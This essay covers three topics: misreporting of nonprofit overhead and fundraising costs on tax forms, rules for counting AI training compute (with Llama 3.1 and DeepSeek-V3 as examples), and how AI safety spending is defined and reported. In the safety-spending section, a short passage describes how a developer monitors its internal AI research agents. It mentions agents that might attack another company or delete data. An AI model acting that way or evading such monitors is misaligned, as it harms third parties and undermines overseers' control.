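For the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, a five-year study, researchers at the Urban Institute and Indiana University's Center on Philanthropy analysed more than 250,000 Form 990s. They found that 37% of non-profits with at least $50,000 in contributions reported no fundraising costs, and 13% of non-profits reported no management costs. Even among organisations that raised $5 million or more in 2000, over 18% reported no fundraising or special-event costs, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*.

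Two of the nine organisations in the case studies had reported zero fundraising costs, and both figures were wrong. One employed a part-time fundraiser and sent out appeals by post. The other had more than $500,000 of these costs in its accounts, but a tax specialist at its audit firm had entered zero on the form. Nobody at the organisation had noticed the error by the time the researchers asked about it almost a year later.

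Some zeros are correct. A separate foundation may do a hospital's fundraising and report the costs on its own form. Allen, Corradino and McAllister (2024), in *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting*, point out that the form doesn't combine the finances of legally separate organisations, and they warn other researchers against treating every zero as an error. Volunteers may also do all the fundraising. The 37% is therefore the share of forms worth checking, some of which are correct. It also leaves out charities that reported some fundraising costs but too little.

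A better test needs a second record of the same spending. Professional telephone fundraisers provide one in the reports they file with state governments, which show how much they collected for each charity and how much they handed over. In the 2006 working-paper version of *Misreporting Fundraising*, Keating, Parsons and Roberts matched reports from eight states to the charities' own tax forms, which gave them 4,063 annual filings by 1,382 non-profits. All of these non-profits had used paid fundraisers, but 16% of the filings showed no fundraising costs and another 20% appeared to show too little. These estimates are conservative because the researchers counted only the largest campaign that each firm ran for a charity in a year.

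In most of the suspect filings, the charity seemed to have recorded only the money that reached it. In the paper's example, a telephone fundraiser collects $25,000, keeps $18,750 and passes on $6,250. The rules require the charity to record $25,000 of income and an $18,750 fundraising cost, which gives it a programme ratio of 58%. If it records only the $6,250, the ratio is 69%. The researchers put 27% of the filings in this group. In a further 9%, the charity recorded the income properly but seemed to have put some of the fundraisers' fees under other purposes, which the joint-cost rules sometimes allow.

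### Mistakes or manipulation?

Keating and colleagues mostly blame a lack of accounting skill. The charities that recorded only their net receipts had median assets of about $255,000, compared with $3.5 million for those that followed the rule, and they were less likely to have auditors. A small charity that receives a cheque for $6,250 might well record $6,250 without thinking about its programme ratio.

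*Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) found that misreporting was more common where charities or their managers had more to gain from a higher programme ratio. Michelle Yetman explained the method in an interview with Byrne (2024), *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*. The team looked for charities that reported no fundraising costs on the tax form but described fundraising on their websites. For some charities it also obtained audited accounts, which often showed fundraising costs missing from the form. The team then estimated the potential gain for each charity or its managers, since earlier work had linked the ratio to both donations and pay. The correlation can't show what any particular manager intended, but it suggests a motive, because simple ignorance wouldn't obviously produce it.

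The two explanations are compatible, and there is good evidence that many charities just struggle with the form. Yetman's later research covered a box that charities must tick if someone has stolen from them, which nobody would tick falsely to impress donors. About 5% of the organisations in the sample had ticked it by mistake, for example because they had sold a building.

Even honest mistakes can bias the figures, because people are more likely to catch the unflattering ones. The missing $500,000 went unnoticed for almost a year. By contrast, a funder told another charity in the case studies that it wouldn't renew a grant, because the charity's tax form showed overhead above 30%. The charity's accounts showed 12%. The form left donated space and professional services out of total spending, and these made up most of the charity's resources. The threat to its grant gave this charity a reason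 to look into how the form worked, which the charity with the flattering zero didn't have.

### Audits and tighter rules

Audits seem to make these figures more reliable. In the telephone-fundraising study, an audited charity was 34 percentage points more likely to record its proceeds properly, after allowing for size and several other differences. Krishnan and colleagues also found less misreporting among charities that used an outside accountant. Neither result proves that the accountants caused the better reporting, since careful charities may be more likely to hire them.

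An ordinary audit may also miss errors in how a charity divides its spending between purposes. Wing and colleagues found gross errors in some audited accounts, even though the non-profits they questioned used accounting firms with non-profit specialists. They concluded that auditors didn't treat the split between purposes as important, and didn't apply audit standards to the tax form, which is the document most donors see. An auditor might establish that a charity spent $1 million without questioning whether $730,000 of that was programme spending. The researchers suggested that auditors warn a charity about weak methods in the first year, insist on a note in the audited accounts in the second, and consider qualifying their opinion in the third.

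The tax authority does little to fill the gap. Yetman told Byrne that the authority is short of resources and that no tax depends on these forms.

Clearer rules have probably done some good. The accountants' 1987 guidance on joint costs left it unclear whether these could include salaries, and charities applied it inconsistently. A stricter version followed in 1998. Glazer and Jaenicke report that, during the consultation, some critics said the new version would overstate fundraising costs and others said it would understate them. Krishnan and colleagues found that charities became less likely to misreport these costs after the new version took effect.

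FASB's 2016 revision required non-profits to explain how they divide shared costs. Its effect on accuracy is harder to judge, because the data in the two main misreporting studies end by 2004. An explanation should help readers spot an odd method, but they can't judge from "we allocate salaries by estimated time" how good the estimate was. Reports of zero overhead also persist in some data. In an undated analysis, StratusLIVE counted 14,751 charities, or 8.6% of those it examined, that reported no overhead of any kind.

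### The starvation cycle

Many people who work with charities think that the programme ratio would do harm even if every figure were accurate. Their argument is known as the non-profit starvation cycle. Donors expect low overhead, so charities spend less on accountants, computers and managers, or report those costs as programme spending. Donors see the lower figures and conclude that other charities could manage on less, which increases the pressure. The Bridgespan Group (2009), which advises non-profits, reported that its clients often agreed they needed better systems but were reluctant to pay for them because their overhead would rise.

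The pressure is well documented. *Paying for Overhead* (Center on Philanthropy at Indiana University, 2013) reports that 53% of the non-profits that lacked money for overhead blamed foundations' preference for funding programmes. Among foundations, 69% said they were willing to fund every type of overhead, but 65% had no history of funding administrative costs.

Evidence of damage comes mainly from the nine case studies. In the Urban Institute's *Getting What We Pay For* (2004), Wing and Hager describe chief executives who neglected parts of their leadership role because they had no experienced fundraiser, and organisations without experienced finance staff that could produce only rudimentary financial reports. They attribute the low spending partly to grants that capped overhead. These accounts are believable, but nine organisations are too few to show how common the problem is. Those with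 thin staffing were also often small, and small organisations have other reasons to be stretched.

Lecy and Searing (2014), in *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, tested the idea on a larger scale, using 288,160 tax filings from 1985 to 2007. Average reported overhead fell from 20.9% to 18.3% of spending, and the decline remained after they allowed for size and type of organisation. They also compared 1998 with 2003, using data on nearly all filers, to check whether a changing sample had produced the trend. They again found a fall among organisations with revenue above $100,000.

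The decline supports the theory, but fairly weakly. It amounts to $26,000 a year for a charity that spends $1 million. Fundraising costs also rose, from 1.8% to 3% of spending, although they worsen the ratio just as much as management costs do. Lecy and Searing attribute this rise to stiffer competition for donations. Their yearly estimates also show overhead reaching its lowest point in 2003 and rising slightly by 2007, which doesn't fit well with a self-reinforcing cycle.

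The bigger difficulty is that Lecy and Searing relied on the same tax forms that other researchers had found to be unreliable. They say they can't separate real cuts from changes in reporting, and assume that both occurred. If charities cut their finance staff, the pressure to lower the ratio has weakened them. If they only reported finance staff as programme spending, they are as capable as before, but donors are misinformed. Lecy and Searing add that no solid research links low overhead to how well charities perform. So the starvation cycle is a plausible account of what funders' demands can do to a charity, but nobody has shown how much good work it has prevented.

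### What imperfect figures still catch

The figures can still warn donors about very bad charities. A choice between two reasonable methods can turn 62% into 73%, but it is unlikely to make a charity that spends almost nothing on its mission look good. The Cancer Fund of America spent more than 55% of its $17 million budget on fundraising in 2005, and the rating site Charity Navigator gave it one star out of four, according to CFO (2007). One of its campaigns raised $3.6 million, of which the charity received less than $450,000.

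But the charity earned that rating by reporting its fundraising costs correctly. If it had recorded only the money it received, as many others did, it would have looked much better. Publicity didn't end the problem quickly either. Lecy and Searing cite a 2013 report that the fund was spending over two-thirds of its budget on fundraising, and 13 times as much on salaries for the founder's family as on programmes. They think ratings guard well against flagrant waste but poorly against the most common kinds of fraud.

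Journalists can at least use implausible figures to find organisations worth investigating. Reporters at Scripps Howard, a news group, found that 41% of non-profits with budgets over $1 million reported no fundraising costs. They compiled a database of these organisations and encouraged local papers to investigate, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

Ordinary donors seem less alert. Jacobs and Marudas, in *Quality of financial disclosures of nonprofit organizations that report zero fundraising expense*, tested whether donors paid less attention to the efficiency figures of organisations that claimed to spend nothing on fundraising. Of their 8,700 observations from 2000 and 2001, 3,033 showed zero fundraising expense. Donors appeared to discount the figures only in education. They may have believed the zeros, or they may have looked only at the programme ratio, which doesn't reveal them. Either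 way, honest charities got little protection from those that misreported.

### Why praised categories fill up

When a spending category earns praise, organisations tend to record costs in it that belong elsewhere, even if nobody is lying. Only 25% of non-profits that receive foundation grants correctly recorded the cost of writing grant proposals as fundraising. One of the nine case-study organisations had a working timesheet system, but its fundraiser still charged proposal-writing to the programme that the grant would pay for. This is understandable, because the programme might not have existed without the proposal.

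Believing in the mission can make this worse. UT Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) describes a study in which lower-paid managers were much more likely to inflate the programme ratio than equally mission-driven managers on higher pay. The researchers think that people who have given up income for a cause feel entitled to distort the figures in its favour. Penalties on the organisation deterred these managers more than penalties on them personally. Safety spending would also earn an AI company praise, and the staff who classify its costs may believe in their mission just as sincerely.

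The joint-cost rule partly solves this problem by making the charity justify the classification that makes it look better. A doubtful mailing counts as fundraising unless the charity can show that it passes all three tests. Most shared costs have no such default, so if an employee can't remember how she spent March, the charity can record her time as programme work.

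## How is training compute counted?

Developers have to calculate the total amount of arithmetic in a training run because data centres don't measure it directly. They can work it out from the size of the model and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Both calculations are short, and most of the disagreement is about which work to include in the total.

### Counting from the model

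A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes in text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes a multiplication and an addition for every parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about another 4. That gives the standard formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

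Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published nearly all the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion pre-training tokens.

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure for pre-training.

Llama is a dense model, so every token passes through all the parameters. Many newer models are sparse and send each token through only a few "expert" sections, so the formula should count only the active parameters, the ones each token uses. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, does this for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With 17 trillion training tokens, the result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, which is about 30 times too high and more than Llama's total.

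The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the same text. In NVIDIA's published benchmark for the Llama model, one training pass over a single sequence takes 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The formula gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶ for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. Attention probably accounts for most of this 9% gap. It takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Meta used sequences 16 times longer towards the end of training, so the formula must underestimate the compute for that stage by more.

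### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The peak is a chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Meta's fact sheet for the Llama models, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Meta reports utilisation of between 38% and 43% at that precision, so 40% is a fair middle value.

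(30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 16% more than the count from the model. Attention may explain over half of the difference, since adding 9% for it raises the lower figure to 4.1 × 10²⁵. Most of the rest probably comes from what the GPU-hours cover. The fact sheet defines them as the total chip time needed to train the model, which could include post-training and restarts, while the 3.8 × 10²⁵ covers only pre-training. Restarts were common, and Meta lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in GPU memory. Its utilisation figures describe the system in normal operation, so the average over every hour was presumably lower. An average of about 35% would make the two counts match.

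The hardware method is only partly independent as a check on the formula. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model needs by the time the chips took, then comparing the result with the chips' peak rate. If they miscount the operations, the same error ends up in both totals.

The hardware method is also sensitive to its inputs. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from the large developers' industry body, describes a version that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation. This would put Llama's total at 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the count from the model. The Forum suggests that companies use such quick methods for an initial assessment. Peak speed also depends on numerical precision. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 8-bit arithmetic, and combining that figure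 with a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak would double the result. CSET points out that many of the available software tools estimate compute instead of measuring it.

### Three sets of rules

Three documents propose definitions of what counts toward total training compute. The Forum's brief has the narrowest definition, which is roughly the operations that went into the final model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should apply the EU's AI Act. An annex gives both formulas but lets developers use any method. The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For most models, developers count only the computing that directly changes the parameters. To check whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes it poses "systemic risk", they must count everything that contributed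 to its capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The broadest boundary comes from researchers. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles:

1. Count all the technical costs and computing that the developer expends upstream of the final system.
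2. Leave out whatever went into existing resources that anyone can obtain for free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the standard regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

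Separate thresholds for money and compute matter because developers can substitute one for the other. A company that pays people to write its training data spends a lot of money but uses almost no compute, while one that generates the data with another model does the reverse. In the itemised report, developers would state the purpose of each activity and justify any estimate or exemption. "Costs" means technical costs, excluding staff pay and hardware purchases.

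This is how the three compare, using the Commission's broader definition:

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded versions of the model | Out | Out, if they only taught the staff something | In |
| Exploratory experiments | No separate rule | Out | In, with grey areas |
| Synthetic data | No rule | In if private, including rejected samples; out if public | In |
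| Training a teacher model | No rule | Out | In |
| Reinforcement learning | No separate rule | In, except for training reward models | In |
| Recomputation to save memory | Out | Out | In |
| Queries bought from another developer | No rule | In, if the answers become private training data | In, by estimate |
| Existing models built into the new one | In, if the developer trains the combined model further | In | Out, if openly available |
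| Testing | No rule | Out | In, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Counts the same | Counts the same | No rule |
| Tolerated error | Approximations that change the total by under 5% | 30% of the reported figure | Left to regulators |
| Several versions of one model | Report only the best in a fixed period, such as six months | Separate rule for modified models | Left open |

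### How much each item matters

**Discarded runs and experiments** make the largest known difference to the count. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final runs for the models it released. They found shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

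These percentages are rough. A single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million, makes up about 40% of their total for MiniMax's final runs. The percentages also measure spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run. Even so, counting only the final run probably leaves out most of the compute.

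It is less clear that all of this work belongs to one model. A failed experiment from March may have shaped three later releases, or none. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity is inevitable and rely on the itemised report to expose it. But they don't say how to divide shared research between models, a problem charities solve with an allocation key. Without such a rule, one company could count an experiment's compute in full for every model that benefited, while another could split it between them.

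**Synthetic data** is text or other material that a model generates for training. Generating a token takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter, because the model's parameters aren't updated, but developers often discard most of the output. The European Commission requires them to count the discarded output too. Suppose a developer wants a trillion tokens from a model the size of Llama 405B and keeps a tenth of what it generates. It would need to generate 10 trillion tokens, which would take 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train Llama. Counting only the tokens it kept would reduce the total to 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

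Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A company could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, but competitors could then use that data too.

The rule sets differ most on teacher models. The Commission counts the compute used to generate a teacher's outputs, if those outputs stay private, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues say the Commission agrees with them on counting teachers, but they were comparing their principles with its draft guidelines, and the final text took the opposite position. Among other changes, the final guidelines raised the threshold for calling a model general-purpose from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

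Leaving teachers out would let a developer train an enormous model, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller one that learned from it and has a modest official total. Counting the teacher in full gives a better idea of what the developer can build, but a worse idea of the particular model on sale. For example, Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. The formula gives about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the 8B model. Adding the teacher would increase that more than fiftyfold and take it well past the EU's 10²⁵ line, although the 8B model scored 69% on a standard test of general knowledge and the 405B model scored 87%.

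**Reinforcement learning** is a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the successful attempts. The Commission's general rule covers it, but the guidelines exempt the training of reward models, which score the attempts. The Forum's brief doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

The standard formula works badly here because much of the computing goes into generating attempts, and the number of attempts can't be inferred from the number of tokens in the training data. Counting from the hardware avoids this problem, but utilisation is uncertain. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that MiniMax used 512 H800 chips for three weeks to train its M1 model this way, or about 258,000 GPU-hours. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for such work, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, though the appendix to their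 article gives 1% to 10%. MiniMax's GPU-hours come to about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP at 5% utilisation and 1.8 × 10²³ at 20%, so the total is uncertain by a factor of four even when the chip time is known exactly.

Developers often use **recomputation** to save chip memory, discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter to the usual 6, which raises the total by a third. Casper and colleagues worry that excluding such work could let developers hide parts of a project. I think the Forum and the Commission have the better argument for excluding recomputation, because the extra operations save memory and don't improve the model. If these operations counted, two developers with identical models could report totals a third apart because one had chips with more memory. The issue doesn't affect Llama's figure for the main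 stage of training, because Meta trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputation.

**Purchased model queries** do not appear in the developer's own chip records. A company that trains on answers from a competitor's model knows what it paid but not how many FLOP the competitor used to generate them. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of computing, though this will often be too high because the price includes the seller's profit. The number of queries can be large. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own.

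If a project starts with the weights (the trained parameters) of an **existing model**, the Commission counts the compute used to produce them. Casper and colleagues exclude it if the weights were openly available, partly because records for open models are often poor. A project that began with Llama 405B would start at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rule and at zero under theirs. Because a company might publish a half-finished model just to remove it from the count, they suggest that regulators still include anything the developer itself released in, say, the six months before the project began.

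Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Llama 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is relative because the same amount of new data takes more computing on a larger model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would be large enough to qualify, but expected the number to grow.

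**Tolerated error** ranges from 5% to 30%. The Forum's 5% applies to approximations, such as ignoring small parts of the network. If NVIDIA's benchmark is right, the short formula isn't accurate enough for Llama by that standard. The Commission's 30% easily covers both Llama totals, and developers must also document their assumptions and uncertainty. That margin is reasonable for a forecast made before a run finishes, but it can make it unclear whether a run has crossed a threshold. A reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could mean anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵. Letting developers choose the method has a similar effect. If the two methods differed by 16%, as they do for Llama, a run could come to 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one and 1.07 × 10²⁵ by the other, and the developer could honestly report the lower number.

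### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known example of a narrow boundary comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 model matched leading American models on many tests at the end of 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million. The calculation was simple and open:

| Stage | GPU-hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
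| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are plausible. V3 is a sparse model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own cost model to check the claim and estimated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. It put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing.

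The report also states that the total excludes earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose its design and data. Many people who repeated the figure left this out. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, and the table has no line for staff.

DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from one of its R1 models, which specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The table has no entry for training R1, which may be its largest omission. Casper and colleagues use this as their main example of how narrow accounting can make a project look far cheaper than it was.

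Under the Forum's rules, DeepSeek's total would hardly change. The Commission would add the compute R1 used to generate the training examples, assuming DeepSeek kept them private, but not the compute used to train R1. Casper and colleagues would add the compute used for R1's training, the earlier research and the discarded experiments.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows that broader total. If the final run took the same share of research computing as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the total cost would be between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may have experimented more or less than those companies did, and some of the work would belong to its other models. Counting the upstream work could also change V3's legal position. The final run used about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model would cross it if the omitted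 work used a little more than twice as much compute as the final run.

DeepSeek disclosed more than most companies do and stated its main exclusions plainly, but readers mistook the price of one training run for the price of developing the model. An itemised account with separate lines for research and for R1 would have made that mistake harder to make, even if some of the lines were only estimates.

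### Does training compute still track capability?

In all three rule sets, lawmakers chose training compute, with reservations, because it gives an early and fairly objective indication of what a model can do. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present, and says it may consider test results in future. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, with compute as one of several triggers for capability tests.

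The evidence that compute predicts performance is strongest within a single family of models. Before training the 405B model, Meta predicted how well the model would answer a set of science questions, using results from much smaller runs and from its older Llama 2 models. The forecast extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

Comparisons between developers are much less reliable. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that V3 matched or beat Llama 405B using 2.8 million GPU-hours on slightly weaker chips, compared with Llama's 30.8 million. It attributes this to better methods, including V3's sparse design. By the formula, V3 also used less than a tenth of Llama's FLOP, so two models of similar ability fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. Part of this apparent efficiency comes from the accounting, because V3 learned some of its reasoning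 from R1, whose training compute isn't included in V3's total. But R1 probably can't explain an elevenfold difference in pre-training, which suggests that much of the efficiency gain is real technical progress.

Such progress also makes fixed thresholds outdated. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a personal computer are relatively close behind the leading models, and concludes that new capabilities will likely be widely available in less than a year. A threshold that captures only the most capable models when lawmakers set it will later miss smaller models that can do the same things.

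Reinforcement learning adds a different problem, because small additions to total compute can change a model a great deal. A standard that includes this stage will record its growth, but perhaps not in proportion to its effects. V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, while the reinforcement learning for MiniMax's M1 took about 50 times as many. But MiniMax also continued M1's pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 46 billion active parameters. At the utilisation rates in the main text of Denain and Wu's article, reinforcement learning added only 2% to 9% to that. V3's post-training took just 0.2% of its total GPU-hours, yet DeepSeek reports that learning from R1 at this stage notably improved the model's reasoning.

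The three totals exclude the computing done when a model is used, unless the model's output goes back into training. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write one token. It uses 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP to answer a question in 500 tokens, and about 100 times as much if it first reasons for 50,000 tokens. A model trained to reason at length can often solve problems this way that it would get wrong in a short answer, but its training compute is the same in both cases. A developer could also give its own researchers or a few favoured customers far more of this computing than the public gets, and the reported figure wouldn't show it.

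The best argument on the other side is about companies more than models. If developers could cheaply copy the leaders' discoveries, compute would soon stop mattering much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is sceptical, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently still need to do their own research. Companies with the most compute can also copy good ideas from smaller ones, especially those that publish their models.

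The evidence that copying saves on experiments is still thin. If it did, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does, but its share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the results inconclusive. To the extent that the argument works, it supports counting development compute, because the leaders' advantage seems to lie in experiments.

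Training compute is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it is a poor way to rank them. A regulator that used 10²⁵ FLOP as its only trigger would have examined Llama 405B but, based on DeepSeek's reported figures, missed V3.

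## What counts as safety spending?

Safety spending is harder to define than training compute, where disagreements are mostly about which operations to include. The same computation can be safety work or product work, depending on why someone ran it. Without an agreed definition, each company that publishes a safety share decides what counts toward it.

### Six kinds of work

**Alignment research** tries to make models do what their developers and users intend. Most people would list it first as safety work, but it has also produced some of the industry's most valuable product improvements. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rank a model's answers, then trained the model to give the kind they preferred. People preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of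 the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, this training took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3. OpenAI presented the work as alignment research, but a company with no interest in safety would also have paid for it to improve its products. OpenAI later used similar methods to make ChatGPT.

**Dangerous-capability testing** checks whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A developer that finds such an ability can add safeguards or delay the release. But some of these tests measure skills that customers want. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that finds software vulnerabilities can help both defenders and attackers. A developer could run one set of hacking tests, use the scores in both its safety report and its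 advertising, and count all the compute as safety spending.

**Monitoring** means checking what models do while they are in use. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that do research inside the company. One system checks every action before the agent takes it, and another reviews the records afterwards. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Spending on such systems can be hard to classify. They might stop an agent from attacking another company, which sounds like safety, but they might also stop one from deleting Anthropic's own data, which any company would pay to prevent. Banks, for example, screen payments for fraud and treat the cost as part of running a bank.

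**Refusal training** teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Similar training stops a model from insulting customers, which mainly protects the brand. If developers teach refusals and helpful answers in the same post-training run, they need an allocation key to divide its compute. If 8% of the examples are refusals, a developer could count 8% of the run as safety work. It could also argue for more, since the model needs examples of harmless requests to learn when not to refuse.

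**Security** protects a model's weights from theft. A criminal group that stole them could remove the safeguards, so Chan and colleagues group security research with safety research. But a company whose main asset is its weights, worth billions of dollars, would protect them even without safety concerns.

**Policy staff** may be the hardest to classify, because they can work for regulation or against it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed Anthropic's stance on SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, among the things it had done that had real downsides for the company. Calvin's list included a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. Counting the policy team's salaries as safety spending means including its work on both measures.

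Amodei's list also included delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions may have cost Anthropic more than some of its research programmes. But the cost is lost revenue, which doesn't appear in expense accounts or chip records, so no definition of safety spending will cover it.

### How the definition decides the share

A hypothetical example shows how much the choices matter. A developer uses 250 units of computing a year, 100 for research and 150 for serving customers. Of the research units, 4 go to alignment research, 3 to testing, 5 to monitoring and 8 to refusal training.

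| What counts as safety | Units | Share of research computing | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 4 | 4% | 1.6% |
| Plus testing | 7 | 7% | 2.8% |
| Plus monitoring | 12 | 12% | 4.8% |
| Plus refusal training | 20 | 20% | 8% |

The developer could truthfully tell the public that it spends 4%, 8% or 20% of its computing on safety, depending on what it counts. The highest figure in the table is more than 12 times the lowest.

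The share can also change while the amount of safety work stays the same. If customers double their use of the product, total computing rises to 400 units, and the 8% falls to 5%. If the developer cancels 40 units of experiments aimed at new capabilities, research computing falls to 60 units, and the 20% rises to 33%. A reader who saw only the rise to 33% might think the developer had expanded its safety programme. Publishing the units beside the percentage would prevent this mistake, though it would also reveal the size of the research budget.

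Measuring spending by compute gives more weight to activities that use a lot of chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic accepts compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on human expertise. Suppose the invented developer has 500 researchers, 40 of whom work on alignment. Alignment then gets 8% of the research staff but 4% of the research compute.

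Converting everything to dollars is of limited help because chips cost so much more than people that alignment's share of spending is close to its share of computing. If each researcher costs $1 million and each unit of computing costs $50 million, alignment research costs $240 million out of $5.5 billion, or 4.4%. Anthropic's spending is somewhat less lopsided, but The Indian Express reports that computing and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025.

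Developers would therefore do better to publish staff numbers as well. Chan and colleagues propose reporting the number of researchers on each team alongside how computing is divided between activities. They expect headcounts to be fairly easy to produce, since personnel departments already keep the records, but companies would have to develop systems to classify their computing. They also suggest software that tracks how researchers spend their time, which would give developers the kind of time records that most charities never kept.

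The compute log that Dean and Larsen propose would help with classification because it records who ran each job and which model and data they used. In their example, one entry filed under monitoring shows a team called "safeguards" running a model that detects misuse. An outsider with access to the log could sort the same hours under a different definition of safety spending. The log would be less useful for classifying an experiment that might serve two purposes, because it records who ran a job more reliably than why they ran it.

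### The figures companies have published

Anthropic's 6% safety share covers the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12% within the AI research that its AI systems carried out. The safety category includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

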